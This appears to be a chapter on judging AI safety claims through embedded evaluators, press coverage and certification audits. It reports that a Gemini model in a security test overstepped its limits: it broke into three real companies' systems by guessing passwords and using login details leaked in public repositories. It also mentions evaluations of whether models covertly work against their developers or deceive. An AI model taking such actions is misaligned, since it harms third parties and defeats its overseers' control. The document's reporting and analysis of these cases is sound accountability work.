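By then, two developers had promised something similar. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors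 should test* that these include time for a company to fix problems before publication. A delay can keep attackers from exploiting a weakness, but it leaves customers uninformed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. One of them, Goodfire, studies the internal activity of models.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | A condition that affects outsiders |
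|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on scored attempts | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
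| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months, compared with three people for six days in the earlier Hugging Face investigation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will provide relevant code, datasets and partly trained models. It may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

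Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise of employee-level access. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. After the October dismissals, that rule may discourage the employees with the most to report from coming forward.

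OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. The critics seem to be right about this, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in 2027, which should make it clearer whether the programme will become a step towards such access.

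Independence also varies among the four. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz sees Goodfire's work as much like a contractor's. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an assessor to evaluate a possible buyer.

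Transluce has secured the right to publish which access it asked for, which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, and it will do so. A list of refusals helps readers because a company with something to hide is more likely to refuse, but it is weak evidence because companies also refuse for good reasons.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to work around. If Transluce found that an unreleased model tended to organise attacks like the one on Hugging Face, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but it could not publish the result to warn other companies whose servers might be at risk.

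## What press coverage adds and distorts

Transluce cannot publish results on OpenAI's internal models, and Wijk and colleagues had to let the company redact their report. A newspaper doesn't need such permission, so it can publish facts a developer would rather keep private. It can also reach people who will never open a system card. But several people shape the story before it reaches those readers. An editor decides that an event deserves a story, a reporter decides whom to ask, and someone writes the headline, which is all that some people read.

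### How the Gemini break-ins became public

In May 2026, the security firm Irregular tested the hacking ability of one of Google's Gemini models by telling it to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* relays the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story. The model had internet access by accident, and the fictional company shared its name with a real one. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real company's protected system. In two others, it searched the web for the name, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and used them to get in.

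| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| End of July | Irregular tells Google |
| Week of 14 September | The Wall Street Journal asks Google about the incidents |
| 18 September | Google publicly confirms them, and says it has told the three companies and federal authorities |

Google had therefore known for about seven weeks, and the public learned of the break-ins roughly four months after the test. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google said the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because they caused no harm. It compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, in which outsiders look for weaknesses and report them. Heather Adkins, who leads security engineering at Google, said the model had "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time it identified a system as real. Jack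 Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out real attacks.

Both descriptions can be true. But a company deciding whether to give Gemini internet access would want to know about the incident either way, so "no harm" seems a poor reason not to disclose it.

Google's confirmation is strong evidence that the break-ins happened, since the company gains little by admitting them. Google's claim that Gemini stopped on its own is weaker evidence, because the company benefits from it. Google also did not name the model, saying only that it was not the newest, so customers cannot tell whether they use the version involved.

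The absence of bad news about Google had been weak evidence that it was safe. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI developers not to have disclosed a security lapse. Until 18 September, someone comparing developers by their published incidents would have thought Google unusually safe.

Other outlets introduced errors when they retold the story. Hindustan Times' headline, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, describes the victims as AI companies, although Google had not identified them. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* splits one break-in into two by treating the shared company name and the guessed passwords as separate cases. It therefore describes four break-ins instead of three, including the two cases of exposed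 login details.

### Why the number of stories does not measure risk

Editors favour events that are surprising, harmful or connected with a famous name. The number of stories about a system's failures therefore depends on more than how often it fails:

stories = users × failure rate × share of failures that the press reports

Suppose one chatbot has 100 million users and fails severely for one in 100,000 of them, while another has a million users and fails severely for one in 10,000.

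| | Popular chatbot | Smaller chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 1 million |
| Severe failures | 1 in 100,000 users | 1 in 10,000 users |
| Cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stories, if the press reports 2% of cases for both | 20 | 2 |
| Stories, if it reports 5% for the popular one and 1% for the other | 50 | 1 |

The smaller chatbot is ten times as dangerous to each user, but it produces a tenth as many possible stories. If editors are also more interested in the popular one, the smaller chatbot may get only a fiftieth as much coverage. To calculate the failure rate, a reader would have to divide the number of stories by the number of users and by the share of failures reported. Companies sometimes publish the number of users, but the share of failures reported is usually unknown. Incident databases built on news stories don't supply it either.

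The share of incidents that gets reported also changes over time. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar incidents involving Irregular, which gave reporters a reason to ask Google about its own tests. A run of stories may therefore reflect more questions from reporters as well as more failures. Publication dates can also mislead, since a chart of AI break-ins by month of publication would place Gemini's in September, although they happened in May.

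A news story is better evidence about the circumstances of a failure than about its frequency. A translator who reads that a chatbot reversed the meaning of a contract clause can't infer how often this happens, but she can include a few clauses with double negatives when she tests a chatbot herself.

### Whose account a story carries

Companies have long supplied much of the news about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

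*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that in the six months after ChatGPT's release, coverage shifted towards experts and political leaders and associated AI more closely with danger. But a company that announces a discovery still has a great advantage on the first day, because few others have seen the evidence.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The system comes from viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The row resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists have adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's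 chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the finding to the United Nations Security Council the same day.

The evidence was *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint that outside reviewers have not yet checked. Yoon, Athukoralage and their four co-authors all work at Anthropic.

Early reports mostly relied on the company's word. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, a report by Reuters, attributes the main claims to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes an outside expert, the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, who called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", and notes that Anthropic had released his remarks. A company is unlikely to release the remarks of an unimpressed expert, so favourable quotations in an announcement are very weak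 evidence for its claims, though Zhang's opinion may be entirely sincere.

A reporter could do better on the same day by reading the preprint. Constantin (2026) used it in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* to report that Anthropic's team had not yet shown that the enzyme was active. The team had found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but not that the enzyme works on them.

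### How the finding grew in the headlines

Two Indian business newspapers ran headlines that went further than the evidence. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) explains that the system's function is still unknown, which undercuts the headline. *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* (Financial Express) acknowledges that commercial uses will take time but also calls the work a breakthrough. The descriptions became bolder although nobody had learned anything new about the enzyme.

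| Where | Description of the finding |
|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reverse transcriptases with "tandem repeat arrays" |
| Anthropic's announcement | An enzyme system "with CRISPR-like repeats" |
| Amodei on X | Something that "could represent a new gene editing mechanism" |
| Goel's headline | A "CRISPR-like gene-editing system" |
| Financial Express's headline | A "new gene-editing tool" |

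Amodei himself had suggested the connection with gene editing, but headline writers dropped his "could". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a report by CNN, shares in companies developing gene-editing technology fell shortly after the announcement. If the announcement caused the fall, investors were reacting to a possible competitor, though nobody had shown that it could edit a gene.

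### The account from Copenhagen

On 27 September, The New York Times reported the doubts of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. The Irish Times ran the story the next day as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

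He gave more detail in an interview with elDiarioAR, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*. He said his team had identified the same sequences in 2022 but had not published them. Claude had access to his draft thesis, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He also denied that the system resembles CRISPR at all.

Mestre sees two possible explanations. Information about his team's work may have reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists may have known more beforehand, and guided the search more closely, than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He told CNN that he found the second more plausible but could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic said it did not train the model on users' transcripts. The overlap could also be innocent, because the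 agents searched public databases, where another group might notice the same repeats. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that such coincidences are not unusual in science, though he considered the allegation serious.

Anthropic had made several claims at once, and Mestre's account affects each one differently:

- **The pattern exists.** His account supports this, because a second group says it found the same thing.
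- **The finding is new.** If he is right, Anthropic was not the first to make it, though it may still have been the first to describe it publicly.
- **Claude found it with little help.** This remains open. Anthropic's scientists chose the kind of enzyme to look for, and Finkelstein pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. But their expertise doesn't show that they steered the agents.

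Yoon and colleagues say that records of the agents' sessions show Claude noticing the repeats while it examined raw DNA. Independent experts could settle much of the dispute about human guidance by reading the full records and instructions. They would also need to inspect the model's training data to find out whether it included Mestre's work.

Sceptical coverage can exaggerate too. According to the elDiarioAR headline, Mestre suspects that AI stole his ideas, but he considers this the less likely explanation. The article also places the New York Times report a few hours after Anthropic's announcement, although four days separated them. Doubts also do not reach everyone who read the original claim. On 29 September, the summary of Bassi's article *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) still presented the work as a major advance because the AI had done it "mostly on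 its own".

### What coverage does to readers' opinions

Critics of AI coverage often object to anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to machines. They fear that people who read that a model "thinks" or "decides" will expect too much of it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this experimentally.

The researchers collected 900 responses from people in the United States and kept the 815 from those who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Four groups read neutral articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. The researchers had edited each article into two versions. In one version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the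 other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

The effect of the wording is the average change in opinion among people who read the human-like version, minus the average change among those who read the other. To judge whether the effect was real, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios comparing the hypothesis that the wording has an effect with the hypothesis that it has none. A factor of 3 in favour of no effect would raise confidence that there is none from 50% to 75%.

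| Comparison of human-like and plain wording | Evidence of no effect | Inconclusive | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both technologies together | 12 outcomes | 1 | 0 |
| Language models only | 7 | 5 | 1 (weak) |
| Recommendation systems only | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The 13 outcomes included who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors. The one weak effect concerned whether AI will match human teachers, and with so many comparisons it may well be due to chance.

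After reading the articles about catastrophe, people did take a less favourable view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and have less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). These figures measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, so some of the apparent drop in confidence could come from the questions. The comparison between the two wordings avoids this problem because both groups answered the same questions.

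None of the outcomes was trust in a particular system. In a 2024 experiment cited by Hou and colleagues, Inie and colleagues did ask participants about trust and found no overall effect of human-like descriptions. In a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy, labelling a car's AI "trustworthy" or "reliable" did not change people's judgements overall either.

These results come from a single sitting, and years of reading that chatbots "want" and "believe" things might have a larger effect. They also exclude careless readers, whom headlines may influence most. For attentive readers, though, which articles an editor prints seems to matter more than the verbs reporters use.

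### Telling original reporting from a restated announcement

A reader can start by checking the source of each important fact. If every one follows "the company said", the article adds little to the announcement, and the reader might as well judge the announcement itself. It is a better sign when the article includes facts that the company disclosed only when asked, such as Google's confirmation of the break-ins.

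Quotations need the same check. Zhang's first-day praise came through Anthropic, whereas CNN interviewed several outside scientists itself. One of them said the results did not demonstrate gene editing. An article that credits another outlet, as the reports on Gemini credit the Wall Street Journal, is best used to find the original.

Many articles mix restated announcements with original reporting. Reuters' account of the enzyme restates Anthropic's announcement, but it also mentions that Reuters had revealed days earlier that the company had quietly set up a laboratory. Restated announcements can also contain useful caveats. The same account notes that earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase itself.

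Original reporting can still rest on one person's word, as the Copenhagen story largely did. The best evidence is documents that a reporter has seen and others can examine. Mestre's dated drafts, for example, could show what his team knew in 2022, though not how Claude found the repeats in 2026.

If the hospital's staff read about Gemini, they should ask their vendor whether its chatbot runs on Gemini, which version, and whether the chatbot can reach the internet. A chatbot that can only write replies to patients could not have broken into those companies, whatever model it runs on.

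## Certification and formal audit

When the hospital asks its vendor which model the chatbot runs on, the vendor may reply with a certificate stating that the chatbot meets a named standard. The certificate can save the hospital a lot of work, because a qualified examiner has already checked the system. But the hospital still has to find out what the examiner checked and how many bad systems that examiner passes.

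### From a standard to a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company that wants a certificate for it goes through a chain of steps, and most other certificates have a similar chain behind them:

1. A committee of experts writes the standard. This one requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assess the risks of its systems, make particular people responsible and correct the faults it finds.
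2. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that a certifier is competent and impartial enough to judge companies against the standard.
3. The certifier examines the company, first by reading its documents and then by interviewing staff and sampling records to see whether people do what the documents describe.
4. If the company passes, the certifier issues a certificate. It has a scope, meaning the activities and products it covers, and an expiry date, usually three years later.
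5. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter examination, called surveillance.
6. If the company stops meeting the standard, the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate.

A customer who sees only a certification logo on a company's website can't tell who issued the certificate, whether it is still valid, or what it covers. A certifier can sell certificates without approval from any accreditation body, and a company can leave the logo up after its certificate is withdrawn. A company with ten AI products may also display the logo above all ten when the certificate covers only how it manages one of them.

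An audit report can describe near misses and things the auditor could not check, while a certificate states only that the audit was passed. A California law will require reports of certain AI audits to describe the audit's limitations and how the company should remedy any deficiencies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). But the auditor gives that report to the company, so a customer who wants to read it will probably have to ask for it.

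### Procedures, products and promises

An auditor can examine how a company works, what a product does, or whether a company has kept its published promises. A favourable result means something different in each case.

| What the auditor examines | Example | What a favourable result supports |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's procedures | ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a working process for managing AI |
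| A product | Conformity assessment in the European Union | The system meets the legal requirements for its intended use |
| Conduct under a published safety policy | Annual audits in Illinois | The developer did what it had promised |

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy. A company could meet it with a chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong, if it had measured the error rate, judged it acceptable for the chatbot's purpose and recorded the decision. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that the assessment firm Schellman had certified it under the standard. Seven months later, faults in Anthropic's servers began to make Claude's answers worse, and the company's own tests missed the decline. The certificate covered how the company manages AI, so the decline doesn't make it false, but a customer would have been wrong to take it as a guarantee of steady answers.

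Conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a product meets European Union law before selling it. The EU's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score people for credit. The requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses on the Act's list, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. An outside examiner, called a notified body, takes part mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

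A CE mark on a hiring tool is usually a supplier's declaration backed by legal penalties. The hospital's chatbot might count as a medical device because it advises patients about their symptoms, and in that case an outside body might have examined it. If an outside body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the CE mark, so the hospital can check.

An audit against a safety policy can be no stricter than the policy. An honest auditor will find it hard to fail a developer that promises only to "take appropriate precautions". A promise to run a specific test before every release is easier to check.

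### The law in late 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the duties apply, a buyer can't treat the lack of an assessment under the Act as a bad sign.

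Illinois has gone further than California in requiring audits. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to undergo an independent audit every year. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. But it concerns catastrophic risks, so the hospital will learn little about medical advice from a good result.

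On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. From January 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone not registered with a state agency from selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that demonstrate their expertise to the agency. The agency can remove that status for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Newsom then ordered the agency to publish its criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

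The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show California legislators narrowing what an audit covers. In one draft, a covered audit assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final law, it assesses the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. When a vendor mentions its "AI audit", a customer may not realise that the audit examines the company's procedures rather than its product.

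Legislators also reduced the legal protection that an audit gives developers. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A later draft let courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over such harm. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but expects that courts may count an audit in a company's favour.

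Immunity would have given every developer a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final wording reduces that incentive, but it also gives developers less reason to seek an audit at all.

The six signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 promised independent assessments. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, however, the accord does not define who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. One developer could therefore keep the promise with a demanding examination and another with a brief, friendly one. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check her point about the missing definitions by reading the accord.

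On 18 November, Newsom released advice from four experts on strengthening California's laws. The experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also recommend licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or skill. The advice covers only catastrophic risks, but the experts argue that licensed auditors would later make it easier to examine systems for other harms. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of it is law yet, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

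### The case for relying on certifiers

Schmidt and Blatt call certification "the most important resource" by which most users, affected people and the general public can judge an AI system. They argue that laypeople can neither examine the system nor easily pick the right experts, so society has to divide the work of assessing it and give some of that work to institutions whose methods are standardised and open to criticism.

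Schmidt and Blatt attach conditions to this claim. Certifiers need recognised standards, and expert communities must keep checking their work. People must also be free to expose misconduct, so Schmidt and Blatt limit the claim to liberal democracies. The developer must also give the certifier a "construction model" describing the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them.

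They also want certifiers to examine the people who use a system. Their rescue robot draws a map of radiation, but the map is designed for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could enter a contaminated laboratory believing it was safe, even though the robot was working as designed. Certifying the robot alone wouldn't address this danger, so they recommend certifying the officer's training too.

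The robot suits their argument well because it has a few trained operators and a limited set of tasks, and a certifier can place a radioactive source in a room and check whether it appears on the map. A general chatbot has millions of untrained users who ask it every kind of question. The certifier cannot train them all, and the standard to apply is much less clear. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks in the United States is a voluntary one from 2023.

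Their other conditions are also hard to meet at present. Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal documents, so few certifiers could obtain a full construction model of a frontier system. And if laypeople can't judge experts, they can't judge certifiers either. Accreditation leaves the same problem, since somebody has to check the accreditation body. The chain of checks can still support trust if it ends with people who can impose penalties, such as a regulator that withdraws licences, a court that awards damages or a newspaper that finds the faulty certificates.

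Schmidt and Blatt argue persuasively that the best most people can hope for is a competent examiner acting on their behalf. A loan applicant, for example, didn't choose the scoring system and can't test it. But the argument doesn't show that today's certifiers deserve that role, and the best evidence on that question comes from other industries.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories that tested a different arrangement. For about half of the factories, they changed four things:

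- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every factory reported as over the limit did exceed it, so did 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report, which means a clean report was more likely to be wrong than right. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

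The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because a second team can measure the same chimney and compare the numbers. If two auditors disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users, there may be no instrument that can settle the question. The experiment is still strong evidence that professional auditors often fail in their formal duty to report the truth when the company they audit chooses and pays them.

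SB 813 still lets a company choose its own auditor and pay the market rate, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That condition stops the company from paying for a particular verdict, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, CalMatters reports.

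In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. These proposals correspond to two of the four changes in Gujarat.

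AB 1405 lets people report an auditor's misconduct and lets the agency investigate it, but complaints reveal only the errors that someone notices. A regulator could also repeat a random tenth of all audits. This would catch other errors, and every auditor would know that its work might be rechecked.

Legislators relaxed a rule on auditor independence before they passed AB 1405. The early drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. The change gives auditors who hope to work for a frontier developer more reason to leave a good impression.

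People also disagree about whether audits should be compulsory. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing merely for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. Audits were compulsory for the Gujarat factories throughout the experiment, yet their accuracy was poor under one set of incentives and much better under another. Whether audits are compulsory may therefore matter less to accuracy than the auditor's incentives do, though it strongly affects which systems seek a certificate.

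### Which systems apply

Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 AI systems are sound, and that a certifier passes 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. If every system applies, the certifier passes 760 sound systems and 80 unsound ones, so about 90% of the certified systems are sound, a useful improvement on the 80% among all applicants.

Now suppose certification is voluntary. The makers of all the unsound systems apply, because they need something to reassure customers, but the makers of only half the sound ones do. The share of certified systems that are sound falls to 83%, even though the certifier is as strict as before.

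| Situation | Sound systems certified | Unsound systems certified | Share of certified systems that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every system applies once | 760 | 80 | 90% |
| All unsound systems apply, but only half the sound ones | 380 | 80 | 83% |
| Every system may try up to three certifiers | 800 | 157 | 84% |
| Every system applies once, and certifiers pass only 5% of unsound ones | 760 | 10 | 99% |

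If unsound systems were about 2.4 times as likely to apply as sound ones, a certificate would not be evidence of soundness, because that ratio would cancel the certifier's preference for sound systems (95% divided by 40%). At higher ratios, a certificate would be a reason for suspicion. The third row of the table assumes that the three certifiers decide independently. In practice they would make some of the same mistakes, so shopping around would help unsound systems somewhat less than the row shows.

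What a missing certificate tells a buyer also depends on who applies. If every system has to apply, only 40 of the 160 without a certificate are sound, or 25%, so a buyer should be wary of them. If applying is voluntary, 420 of the 540 without one are sound, or 78%, almost the same share as before anyone applied. The hospital shouldn't reject a vendor merely for lacking a voluntary certificate that few good vendors seek.

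Something like this seems to have happened with websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with a seal from the company TRUSTe with the results of automated tests for dangers such as spam and harmful downloads. The tests classed 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The seal had a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.45, so it was evidence against a site. Most sites with the seal were still harmless, and the effect did not appear with BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter requirements.

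Edelman's tests did not measure everything TRUSTe examined, which was mainly how sites handled personal data. But visitors probably read the seal as a more general assurance, and if so, it misled them. A certifier can prevent this by failing more of the unsound applicants, as in the last row of the table, or a law can prevent it by requiring every system to apply. Strictness helps more in the example, because it matters little which systems apply when hardly any unsound ones pass. Even if half the sound systems did not apply, 97% of the systems the strict certifier passed would be sound.

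### A legal duty that few employers visibly met

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If a tool approves 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

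In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues describe how 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires for job applicants.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report on its website may use no such tool, may have interpreted the law narrowly, or may be ignoring it. A job applicant therefore learns almost nothing from a missing report. Employers with bad results also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, so the published audits may look better than a full set would.

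Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's law lets companies decide whether it covers them and relies on an enforcer that seldom finds violations. An AI audit law could avoid both weaknesses. A public list of every system that must be audited would help with the first, because people could see which reports were missing.

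### What labels do to people's trust

Most people who encounter a certificate will see it in the form of a label. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about such labels and surveyed 302 others, chosen to resemble the general population. A label increased participants' trust in AI and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, but more so when the stakes were high. In the interviews, a label could ease worries about privacy and data security more readily than worries about how well a model performs.

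People seem to rely on labels most when a mistaken certificate would do the most harm. The participants judged descriptions of AI systems, and the study did not test whether the labeled systems would have deserved the extra trust, so a false label would presumably have raised trust just as much as a true one.

Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if it would fall when the system got worse. Someone who trusts a label can meet that test without examining the system, but only if the certifier notices the decline and withdraws the label, and she hears about it. Surveillance and withdrawal connect her trust to the system's quality, so a label that nobody ever loses does not provide that connection.

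Reassuring labels do not all have the same effect. The reassuring adjectives that Dorsch and Deroy tested on a car's AI made no overall difference, perhaps because an adjective, unlike a certification label, does not imply an independent check. The studies of adjectives and certification labels also differed in their questions and in the systems they described.

Surveys suggest that the public wants outside checks. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 83% would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurances in place, which included human oversight and monitoring as well as independent verification. In a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced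 models.

These answers show that people like the idea of assurance, but not that they can tell a good certificate from a bad one. The global survey also grouped several measures together, so the 83% does not measure support for certificates alone. If people trust all labels about equally, a company gains as much from the cheapest certificate as from the strictest, and strict certifiers lose business. Minimum requirements for certifiers, such as California's planned criteria, protect strict certifiers as well as the public.

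### Certificates for systems that keep changing

A developer that updates its model every four weeks produces 39 versions over the three years a typical certificate lasts. Annual surveillance audits could examine at most a few of them. A certificate for the behaviour of one version would be out of date within a month, but customers could still see the logo for the remaining 35 months.

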